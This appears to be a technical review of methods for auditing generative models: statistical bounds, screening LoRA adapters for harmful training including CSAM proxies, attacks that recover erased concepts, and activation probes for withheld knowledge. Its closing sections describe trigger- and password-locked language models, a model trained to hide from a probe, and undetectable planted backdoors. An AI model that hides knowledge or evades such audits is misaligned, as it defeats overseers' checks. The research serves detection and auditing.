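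Checking thousands of pictures by hand is tedious, so the auditor may use an automatic detector. If it catches 90% of the pictures with glasses, it flags a random picture with probability at least $0.9p$, where $p$ is the probability that a generated picture contains glasses. If it flags none of 3,000 pictures, the auditor can be 95% confident that $0.9p$ is at most 0.1%, and so that $p$ is at most 0.11%.

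The detector's 90% detection rate is itself an estimate. If the auditor tested it on 100 pictures with glasses and it caught 90, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 82%. Allowing for both sources of error while keeping 95% confidence overall raises the bound to 0.15%. The detector may also do worse on generated pictures than on the photographs used to test it. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common problem.

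The samples also have to be independent. If the 3,000 pictures come from 30 prompts with 100 pictures each, they are weak evidence about any other prompts. The auditor could then conclude only that at most about 10% of prompts reliably produce glasses.

### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled outputs

An auditor can usually generate far more pictures than anyone has time to label. The unlabelled pictures can make an estimate from a few labels more precise, but they cannot identify the named concept by themselves, as the impossibility theorem established.

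Suppose a detector $d$ marks each of $N$ unlabelled pictures with 1 for glasses or 0 for none. A person gives the correct answer $c$ for another $n$ pictures, and the detector marks those too. The estimated rate of glasses is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(c_j - d(x_j)\big).$$

The left-hand sum is the share of unlabelled pictures that the detector flags. The right-hand sum corrects this share by the detector's average error on the labelled pictures, so the estimate is right on average however bad the detector is. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

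Suppose 5% of the pictures have glasses, and the detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. With 1,000 labels and no detector, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.35 percentage points. Adding the detector and 100,000 unlabelled pictures cuts it to 0.76 points, which would otherwise take about 3,200 labels.

This estimate works badly when the concept is almost absent. If only 0.1% of the pictures have glasses, the detector's false alarms outnumber the real cases by about ten to one, and the estimate is less precise than one from the labels alone. Having people check the pictures that the detector flags works better.

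Suppose the detector flags 10,000 out of a million pictures, people look at all 10,000, and none has glasses. If the detector catches at least 90% of pictures with glasses, the true rate is at most 3.3 in a million. Labelling 10,000 random pictures and finding no glasses would support a bound of only 300 in a million, which is about 90 times looser for the same amount of human work.

The improvement depends on knowing how often the detector misses glasses. An auditor who does not know this also has to label some unflagged pictures, and if 3,000 of those contain no glasses, the bound goes back up to about 0.1%. Measuring the miss rate requires examples of the concept, which an auditor may not have.

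### Why researchers look inside adapters

When nobody may generate the pictures, the evidence has to come from inside the model. Most recent work on this concerns LoRA adapters, because people use them to specialise image generators for particular subjects and then share them in large numbers. An adapter leaves a layer's original weights $W$ alone and adds a change $\Delta W$:

$$W' = W + \Delta W = W + BA.$$

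$B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one, so they take up little space. An adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 may be about 25 megabytes, compared with about 5 gigabytes for the full model. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, has reported that users trained hundreds of thousands of adapters in one month. No team could search for prompts and inspect the resulting images for every adapter.

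The descriptions that come with adapters are not reliable enough to replace an inspection. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected the files and descriptions of 63,288 adapters from one large site for *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. Only 21% came with detailed training records, and uploaders can write whatever they like in the descriptions.

### Comparing a model with its base version

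Yuan and colleagues developed PAIA, which checks whether a fine-tuned model has learned to draw a particular celebrity, cartoon character or other distinctive subject. The auditor supplies the fine-tuned model, the base model it came from, and a small set of pictures of the subject.

A diffusion model fine-tuned on pictures of a celebrity should predict the noise in such pictures differently from its base version. One auditing method measures this difference as an error score. It learns the normal range of scores from unrelated images and flags the celebrity if their pictures score outside that range.

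The auditor does not need to know which prompt produces the subject. This helps because people who share adapters often tie the subject to an invented trigger word, so typing a celebrity's name might not produce their likeness. Yuan and colleagues found that the prompt influences denoising mostly in the early steps, so PAIA uses only the later ones.

The method was over 90% accurate on two sets of models: 320 that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, covering 50 celebrities and 10 cartoon characters, and 690 from CivitAI. It was also 18 to 40 times faster than the methods they compared it with.

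That is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but a certificate would need far fewer errors. Errors also add up when an auditor checks many subjects. If the auditor sets the threshold so that 5% of subjects the model never learned look like outliers, checking the model for 1,000 celebrities it never learned will produce about 50 false flags.

PAIA also needs pictures of the subject. A film studio has them for its own characters, but an auditor looking for illegal imagery usually cannot lawfully hold any.

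### Reading activations on random noise

Suriyakumar and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the model pure noise. Their method, Gaussian probing, which they published in April 2026, attaches an adapter to its base model and runs the denoising process from many random starting points. It records the activations of a chosen layer at each step and averages them:

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j).$$

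Here $\Delta$ is the adapter's change to the weights, $\nu_j$ is one of $m$ random noise images, and $H^{(t)}$ is the layer's activations at step $t$ of $T$. The researchers used 1,024 noise images per adapter in their controlled tests, so the random error in the average is 1/32 of that from a single noise image.

The average can reveal an adapter's content because a small change to the weights shifts the activations by a roughly proportional amount:

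$$H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu) - H^{(t)}(0;\nu) \approx J_t\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta).$$

$J_t$ is the matrix of each activation's sensitivity to each weight, and $\mathrm{vec}(\Delta)$ is the adapter's weight changes written as a single vector. If adapters trained on similar content shift the activations in similar directions, a simple classifier can learn to recognise those directions.

The classifier learns from adapters labelled by whether they were trained on the harmful category. The auditor therefore needs no labelled pictures, but someone must supply labelled adapters, including some trained on the harmful category.

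To test the method, the researchers trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography. They varied the size of the adapters, the learning rate, the length of training and other settings, so that the classifier could not succeed by recognising a particular way of training. They then tested it on adapters from datasets not used in its training. With some base models, a classifier given a compressed version of the raw weights did better than Gaussian probing. The researchers attribute this to the weights revealing which dataset an adapter came from, which would be little help with an adapter trained on someone's private collection.

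They also tested adapters from public sites and adapters for child sexual abuse material, which they accessed through authorised organisations. They report that the method reliably detected both pornographic and illegal adapters. This is the most relevant evidence so far for certifying the absence of illegal imagery, because the tests included the actual target rather than only a harmless substitute.

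Gaussian probing runs the process that generates an image but never decodes the result into a viewable picture. A complete run still produces a compressed image that needs only decoding. The Crime and Policing Act's rules on deleting intimate images treat data that can be converted into a photograph as a photograph. Those rules serve a different purpose, but a site should probably take legal advice before running suspect adapters this way.

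### A fingerprint from the weights

Africa and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, published a method in July 2026 that does not run the model at all. They start from a simplified picture of what an adapter learns. It has to recognise a cue in the layer's input, such as a trigger word, and then add something to the output that steers the picture towards the subject. If $a$ is the cue, $w$ the direction added to the output and $\gamma$ the strength of the effect, the matrix $\Delta W$ has the entries

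$$\Delta W_{ij} = \gamma\, w_i\, a_j.$$

The adapter always adds some multiple of $w$, and the multiple grows as the input gets closer to the cue. The researchers recover the direction of $w$ by computing $u_1$, the leading left singular vector of $\Delta W$, which is the direction of the largest output the matrix can produce from a unit-length input.

For example, let $w = (3,4)$, $a = (1,0)$ and $\gamma = 1$. Then

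$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8),$$

which is $w$ scaled to length one. Doubling the adapter's strength doubles every entry in the matrix, and changing the cue to $(0,1)$ moves the numbers to the other column, but $u_1$ stays the same in both cases. (Its sign is arbitrary.) A real adapter changes many layers, so the researchers join the vectors from its cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the picture. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this gives a fingerprint of 12,480 numbers.

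A classifier then has to learn which fingerprints go with which subjects. Africa and colleagues could not lawfully train illegal adapters, so they used proxy training, in which the classifier learns from harmless adapters that differ in a related way. Their adapters differed in the age of the people in the training pictures, which were computer-generated faces of adults, youths and children.

AUROC measures the classifier's success. For two groups, it is the probability that the classifier gives a random member of the target group a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The classifier's average AUROC was 0.976 on 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, covering ages, plants and animals, birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. It was 0.993 when the task was only to tell adults, youths and children apart.

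Control experiments suggest that the fingerprint reflects the subject of the pictures. With shuffled labels, the AUROC fell to 0.50. Classifiers trained to predict training settings, such as each adapter's learning rate, also did no better than chance. Shuffling the captions barely affected how well the subject could be recognised. All the faces in the age comparison came from one collection, so differences between collections cannot explain the score of 0.993.

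Africa and colleagues report similar results for SDXL and FLUX, two newer families of image generators. These results matter because FLUX accounted for 69% of the adapters in their survey, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for only 4%. Each base model needs its own classifier, so when a new base model becomes popular, someone has to train another set of harmless adapters.

The main weakness is that the classifier detects a proxy, children's faces, rather than abuse images themselves. The researchers tested only harmless adapters, so they did not show whether it would also recognise adapters trained on abuse images. It could easily flag an adapter that a parent had made from family photographs. A site would therefore need further evidence, perhaps from a separate screen for sexual content, before treating a flag as a sign of illegal training.

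The fingerprint also keeps only the strongest change in each layer. If someone trained an adapter mostly on landscapes and a little on glasses, $u_1$ might represent the landscapes alone. Using the three strongest directions raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.979 to 0.985 in one comparison, but each adapter in that benchmark had a single subject, so the benchmark did not test this weakness.

None of these methods needs a generated picture, but all of them need labels of some kind:

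| Method | What it reads | Labels it needs | Runs the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIA (Yuan and colleagues) | Noise-prediction errors, compared with the base model | A few pictures of the concept, and pictures known to be unrelated | Yes |
| Gaussian probing (Suriyakumar and colleagues) | Average activations on random noise | Adapters marked as harmful or harmless | Yes, without decoding pictures |
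| Weight fingerprint (Africa and colleagues) | The strongest direction of change in each layer | Harmless adapters marked by subject | No |

### False alarms and misses

Even an AUROC as high as 0.993 is a poor guide to how often a flag is right. Suppose a screen for illegal adapters has this AUROC, and its scores for harmful and harmless adapters follow two bell curves of equal width. A site receives 100,000 adapters, 100 of them harmful, and sets the threshold so that the screen flags 1% of the harmless ones.

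The screen then catches about 87 of the 100 harmful adapters. It also flags 999 harmless ones, so only 8% of the adapters it flags are harmful. A stricter threshold that flags 0.1% of the harmless adapters reduces the false alarms to 100, but the screen then misses 35 of the harmful adapters.

| Share of harmless adapters flagged | Harmful adapters caught | Harmful adapters missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
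|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87 | 13 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 65 | 35 | 100 | 39% |

If the concept is glasses, a person could settle each false alarm by generating a few pictures. But nobody may generate illegal imagery without legal authority, so a site screening for it might have to choose between removing hundreds of lawful adapters and passing all of them to the police or a child-protection organisation. An authorised tester could resolve these cases much faster, which is one practical argument for a legal defence for such testing.

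A clean result still makes it less likely that an adapter is harmful. With the 1% threshold, about one in 7,600 unflagged adapters is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of all uploads. But this estimate assumes that harmful adapters resemble the ones used to measure the screen. Someone who knows about the screen and tries to avoid it may be much more likely to get through.

Measuring a screen's miss rate requires harmful adapters, and the sampling bound applies to them too. If a screen catches all of 60 harmful test adapters, its true miss rate could still be almost 5%. If the developers tested it only on harmless proxies, they have not directly measured how often it misses the real target.

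### What "not flagged" leaves open

Suriyakumar and colleagues screen for direct specialisation, meaning training an adapter on data from the harmful category. They explicitly exclude merged models and combinations of adapters. An adapter that passes their screen shows no sign of direct specialisation, but users may still be able to generate the concept with it.

A model whose adapter passes the screen may still be able to generate the sensitive concept because the base model already could. An adapter whose weights are all zero has no specialisation for a screen to find, and the model can still draw everything it could before. If Stable Diffusion can draw glasses, it can probably still do so with an adapter for watercolour landscapes. The same problem arises with illegal imagery, since Africa and colleagues cite research suggesting that even unmodified base models can generate child sexual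 abuse material unintentionally.

These methods are not much help with the base model. PAIA and the weight fingerprint both measure how a model has changed from an earlier version, and a base model has no earlier version. Gaussian probing could run on a base model, but its classifier would have to be trained on many similar models whose abilities the auditor already knew, and few such models exist.

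Users can also combine adapters by adding their changes together:

$$W' = W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2.$$

A user might combine an adapter for a particular person's face with another for a style of glasses. Neither adapter was trained on that person wearing glasses, but the combined model may well draw it, just as the models in the filtering study by Creţu and colleagues combined children and glasses. A site could screen combinations as well as single adapters, but there are too many combinations to check them all. About 43,000 of the adapters in the survey by Africa and colleagues were for FLUX models. If all FLUX models were compatible with one another, which some may not be, these adapters would form about 900 million pairs, not counting different strengths for each adapter or the addition of a third.

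These limits match the distinction in section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act. Screening an adapter helps investigate whether someone made or adapted it to create prohibited images. Testing whether a model can be used to create such images is a broader task that usually means trying to make the model produce them.

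## Trying to bring back a concept declared absent

In a recovery test, an auditor tries to make a model generate a concept that it supposedly lacks, whereas adapter screens look for traces of what someone trained a model to do. Most published tests target concepts that a developer has erased from a diffusion model, and the results depend on the erasure method and on how much help the test gives the model. Auditors in the UK could not safely run these tests for illegal imagery without the kind of legal defence that the Crime and Policing Act lets ministers create.

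### How developers erase a concept

A text-to-image diffusion model usually predicts the noise in an unfinished picture $x_t$ twice, once with the prompt's embedding $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The software then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon(x_t,c) - \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\big).$$

The part in brackets is the guidance, and a strength $s$ above 1 makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. The prompt influences the picture mainly through cross-attention layers, which mix information from the words into each part of the image.

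Many erasure methods change this connection. UCE (unified concept editing) recalculates the cross-attention weights in a single step, so that "glasses" has the same effect as a replacement term while other words keep their own effects. ESD (erased stable diffusion) fine-tunes the model so that "glasses" steers it away from generating glasses. Such edits can change only a small part of the model. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weights that carry the prompt into the cross-attention layers make up 2.23% of the denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

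Other methods try to remove the model's ability to draw the concept. Gradient ascent trains the network to be worse at predicting the noise in pictures of glasses. The task-vector method trains a copy to draw glasses more readily, then subtracts those weight changes from the original model. STEREO searches for inputs that still produce the concept and fine-tunes the model against them.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two possible effects of an edit. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from glasses when prompted for them but could still draw them given some other input. In destruction-based removal, pictures with glasses become unlikely whatever the input, and the model draws something similar instead.

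Ordinary outputs are not enough to distinguish a model that has lost a concept from one that no longer produces it for a particular prompt. A diffusion model draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is a random string of letters, so if a prompt for glasses gives a good picture without them, this shows only that the prompt no longer leads to glasses.

### Different tests, different recovery rates

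Lu and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, targeting ten objects, such as a church and a golf ball, and three artists' styles. They used classifiers to check whether each generated image contained the target concept. After erasure with UCE, one of the seven methods, the concept appeared in 4.4% of images from ordinary prompts, but in 71.2% when a program optimised the input embedding to bring it back.

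STEREO was much more thorough, with 0.0% under ordinary prompts and 6.3% under optimised embeddings. It also did more damage to unrelated concepts, which classifiers recognised in 52.8% of its images, compared with 75.0% for UCE.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Optimised embedding | Optimised wording | Unrelated concepts still drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
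| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

Results for RECE, which repeatedly edits out embeddings that bring the concept back, depended heavily on the choice of test. Optimised wording recovered the concept only 7.2% of the time, so an auditor who tried nothing else might have called the erasure fairly good. Optimised embeddings recovered it eight times as often. For the task-vector and gradient-ascent models, however, optimised wording recovered more than optimised embeddings did.

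General damage to the model may explain some of STEREO's low recovery rate, since a model that draws everything badly will also draw the erased concept badly. It can't explain all of it, because the model still drew unrelated concepts about half the time but drew the erased one in only 6% of the strongest attacks.

On the project page for the final version of the paper, Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. They recovered the concept in about 17% of images after UCE without an optimised input, using standard sampling software that adds fresh randomness at every step. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a prompt that looks safe in an initial test may reproduce the erased concept when the picture starts from different, but still ordinary, random noise. A few clean pictures per prompt are therefore weak evidence that the concept will stay absent, even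 for users who are not trying to get round the erasure.

### An audit using sparse features

All these tests work from outside the network, through its inputs or its sampling. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the activations could restore an erased concept while the prompt and the weights stayed the same.

They wrote pairs of prompts that described the same scene and differed only in the concept, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other. They kept a case only if the original model drew the cat and the erased model did not. Then they trained sparse autoencoders on the original model's activations and used the learned features to compare the two models.

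For each feature $i$, let $\mu_{N,i}$ be how much more strongly it responds to "cat" than to "dog" in the original model, on average, and let $\mu_{E,i}$ be the same difference in the erased model. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the share of the response that persists is

$$R_i = \min\!\big(1,\ \max(0,\ \mu_{E,i}/\mu_{N,i})\big).$$

A feature whose difference falls from 2.0 to 0.3 has a persistence of 0.15. The researchers selected 30 features that responded consistently to the concept and weakened the most after erasure. They added the original model's average response on those features to the erased model's activations while it generated scenes held back for testing. The addition was the same for every prompt and random starting point.

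As a control, they added the same values to other features chosen at random. They counted a concept as recovered only if the real intervention beat this control by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test.

Of the 78 combinations of six erasure methods and 13 concepts, 67 had enough usable cases. The concept came back in 21 of the 23 combinations involving objects and all five involving nudity, but in only 5 of the 19 involving artists' styles and 9 of the 20 involving copyrighted characters and logos.

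Even those lower figures come mostly from a few concepts. In all five cases where a style came back, it was Seurat's, and a check on two of those cases suggested that the detector might be responding to pointillism in general. Monet's style never came back. Stormtroopers returned in all four combinations the researchers could test and Spider-Man in three of five, but Pikachu returned in only one of six.

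The researchers rightly call these results exploratory. They used two rules for choosing where in the network to intervene, and the totals count a combination as recovered if either rule worked. On its own, one rule recovered 22 of the 67 combinations and the other recovered 37. The researchers had also looked at results on the test scenes before settling some of the design.

After the exploratory tests, the researchers fixed one intervention in advance and generated new images from a model whose concept of cats had been erased with UCE. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the intervention and in none of the 48 controls. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the effect is probably real. But the 15-point difference falls short of the 20-point margin the researchers had set, and the same combination had scored 76% in the exploratory tests. In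 a small trial on FLUX, a newer generator, with a different object and erasure method, the detector found the object in 11 of 48 images with the intervention and 8 of 48 controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Detectors can also report a concept when an image contains only fragments of it. Some "recovered" images had cat fur but no cat, and in others repeated bicycle frames crowded out the person the prompt asked for. Three people judged a sample of the cat images, and 10 of 20 showed a recognisable cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 controls.

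### When the test supplies the concept

If the erased model draws a cat after the intervention, it may have kept the ability to draw cats, with the added activations only triggering it. Or the activations may have described a cat well enough for a model that had lost the concept to draw one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and they found that their intervention could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it. The random control can't distinguish between the two explanations, because random features don't describe a cat.

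This problem is easiest to see with inpainting, where the auditor hides part of a picture of the concept and has the model fill the gap. Lu and colleagues reason that a model with no knowledge of the concept should not be able to do this correctly. Their classifier still found the concept in 61.7–69.1% of the pictures completed after erasure, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model.

The 61.7% is for gradient ascent, which had allowed only 0.6% under optimised embeddings. It is weak evidence that the model kept most of the concept, because the classifier scored the whole picture, including the part that the auditor had supplied. If someone hides the bridge of a pair of glasses and leaves the lenses and arms visible, a classifier will probably detect glasses whatever the model generates in the gap. When Lu and colleagues looked at the pictures, they found that gradient ascent and STEREO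 had produced little or no meaningful inpainting.

A separate score for the hidden region showed clearer differences between methods. This is a better measurement, but a model could still complete a church by continuing the visible walls and roof.

In another test, the original model starts a picture and the erased model finishes it. Pictures finished by the same STEREO model contained the concept 3.2% of the time when the original model did the first 5 of the 50 steps, and 21.2% of the time when it did the first 10.

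The same concern applies to other tests. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) starts the model from a noisy version of a reference picture and states that this starting point inherently preserves information about the concept. Lu and colleagues also steer generation with a classifier they trained to recognise the concept, so the classifier adds its own information about it. An optimised embedding can also contain a description of the concept, perhaps the equivalent of "two rings and a bridge". *TINA+* (2026) tries to exclude some false positives by suppressing spurious routes to an image that are inconsistent with the diffusion process.

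Repeated attempts can inflate a score even when they give the model no information about the concept. In one test, Lu and colleagues added extra noise during generation, ran the model several times and kept the image that most resembled the concept. If a model draws the concept in 4.4% of independent attempts, at least one of seven attempts will succeed 27% of the time. The comparison should therefore give ordinary sampling the same number of attempts and keep its best image by the same criterion.

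The best control for supplied information is a model that never had the concept. The auditor would run the same test on the original model, the erased model and a model trained in the same way on data without the concept. If their recovery rates are $r_N$, $r_E$ and $r_0$, a simple comparison is

$$\frac{r_E-r_0}{r_N-r_0}.$$

This is 0 if the erased model does no better than the never-trained one and 1 if erasure made no difference. Suppose a never-trained model scored 60% on the inpainting test. Gradient ascent's 61.7% would then give a value of about 0.10. If the never-trained model scored 10%, the same 61.7% would give 0.76. Lu and colleagues did not test such a model, so their inpainting scores are compatible with either reading. (The ratio compares test scores and does not measure how much information a model retains.)

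The art-free model that Ren and colleagues trained on photographs shows that such a control can work. They applied StyleAligned, a method that transfers the style of a reference picture to new images, to both that model and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The similarity score between the outputs and the artist's paintings was 0.47 for Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 for the art-free model. With a LoRA adapter trained on a few paintings, the art-free model reached 0.34. StyleAligned separated a model trained on a lot of art from one trained on almost none, but success after further training is much weaker evidence that the model already encoded the style.

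Some of that gap may have another cause, since the art-free model was trained on 9 million images, compared with 600 million for Stable Diffusion, and used a different text encoder. A proper control would differ only in the concept, but training one would be expensive. The art-free model took 11,432 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 took about 150,000. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) treats the output of a retrained model as the ground truth for erasure, but does not include one because training it was too expensive.

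An easier substitute is a concept created after the model's training ended, like the cartoon creature that Creţu and colleagues used to imitate perfect filtering. If a test makes the model draw such a creature, the test must have supplied the design or helped the model assemble it from other parts. The comparison is fair only if the new concept is about as hard to draw as the erased one, which would be hard to arrange for a painter's style.

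Tests that add activations need a more careful control. Two models trained from different random starting weights may use different directions for the same concept, so a "cat" direction from one would probably fail in the other even if both could draw cats. A developer could avoid this problem by first training a single model on data without cats, then continuing to train one copy of it with cats and another without them.

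### What a failed attempt covers

The results for styles show that failing to recover a concept with one method does not prove it is absent. Shi and colleagues could not recover Monet's style with their 30 sparse features, whatever the erasure method. When they instead added the average difference across all the activations at the chosen places, Monet's brushwork returned, as did Van Gogh's and Kirchner's. Averaged over all the style combinations, this simpler intervention succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 24% for the sparse one. One possible reason is that a style affects the whole picture and so involves more directions than a few features can cover.

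The rule for choosing features also mattered. For cats erased with UCE, features selected by a rule from earlier work brought the cat back in 21 of 48 images, compared with 8 of 48 for the researchers' own rule. The rule for choosing where to intervene mattered too. With one version of ESD, which leaves the cross-attention weights unchanged, no concept came back under one rule, but five did under the other.

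Sampling error also adds uncertainty, even for that one intervention. Each combination had at most 40 test images, so zero recoveries would be compatible with a true recovery rate of about 7%.

A developer might respond by auditing the model as part of the erasure process. The method of Deng and colleagues searches around each concept's embedding for directions that could bring the concept back, and edits the model at the weakest point it finds. It edits both the cross-attention layers and the self-attention layers, which pass information between parts of the picture. It then fine-tunes both, checking each separately so that one cannot compensate for what the other has lost.

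After Deng and colleagues erased ten objects at once from SDXL, three kinds of adversarial prompt succeeded 14.5–17.2% of the time, compared with 68.2–80.4% for STEREO, the strongest earlier method. They also gave each model a partly noised picture of the concept and had it finish the picture without a prompt. A classifier's average confidence that the result showed the concept was 0.18 after their method and at least 0.62 after the others. Their other audit score is harder to interpret because it measures similarity to the original picture of the concept, yet they read a higher value as better removal.

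With a success rate of about one in six, the concept is still far from absent. Deng and colleagues also concede that what their assessment can establish "is bounded by the audit itself". They used one kind of internal audit and three prompt attacks, and did not test attacks adapted to their method or whether further training would restore the concept.

If a developer uses an audit during erasure, passing that audit is weaker evidence that the concept is gone, because the model may have changed in exactly the ways the audit measures. An independent auditor should reserve at least one test that the developer has not trained against.

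### Concealed and erased knowledge in language models

A language model that gives a wrong answer may have no access to the right one, or may have learned to withhold it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one.

The method gives a model a multiple-choice question and reads the activations at the end of each option. It computes the average difference between the activations for the correct option and those for the decoys, using questions that the model answers correctly when nothing makes it withhold answers. On a new question, the method picks the option whose activations lie furthest in that direction. With four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

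The method found the withheld answer 85% of the time in a model that Dingeto had trained to give wrong answers unless the prompt contained a trigger. The figure was 93% for a model that needed a password and 90% for one with a safeguard that disrupts its harmful answers, both from other researchers. But after Dingeto used an unlearning method called RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, recognition fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions that the model had never been able to answer.

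Those unknown questions serve the same purpose as a never-trained image model. The test includes the right answer among the options for both known and unknown questions, so comparing the two shows how much the options alone reveal. This control takes much less compute than training another model.

With a different unlearning method and model, recognition fell only from 91% to 51%. When Dingeto removed only knowledge about cybersecurity, recognition still fell from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry.

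An auditor cannot tell from a low score whether the model's knowledge was erased or the model never had it. An auditor who also has the model from before unlearning can see that the score used to be high, but "erased" still has a limited meaning. Dingeto uses the word when no prompt, password or trigger brings the answer back, even if light further training may restore some of it.

A deceptive developer can also defeat the method. Dingeto trained a model to hide its recognition from this readout, and the score fell to the level for unknown questions, although the model still answered 71% of questions correctly when given its trigger. The test can therefore check an honest attempt at unlearning, but it cannot support a certificate that must hold even if the developer trained the model to pass.

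### What the weights reveal and what they can hide

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that someone who has a model's weights from before and after an edit can often identify which concepts the developer erased and estimate how many there were. This could expose private people who had asked a developer to remove their likeness, even if every attempt to regenerate their faces failed.

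Weights are much poorer evidence about training data. Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that different datasets can lead to the same weights, so the weights alone cannot prove that a developer left particular pictures out.

Some hidden behaviour may also be impossible to find in any reasonable time. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if secure digital signatures exist, a developer can plant behaviour that no efficient test of a model's outputs will detect. Under a stronger assumption related to lattice problems, they also proved that for some simple networks, efficient tests fail even with access to the weights. Nobody has proved or refuted either assumption. The result about outputs needs only one secure signature scheme to exist, so breaking a particular scheme would not overturn it.
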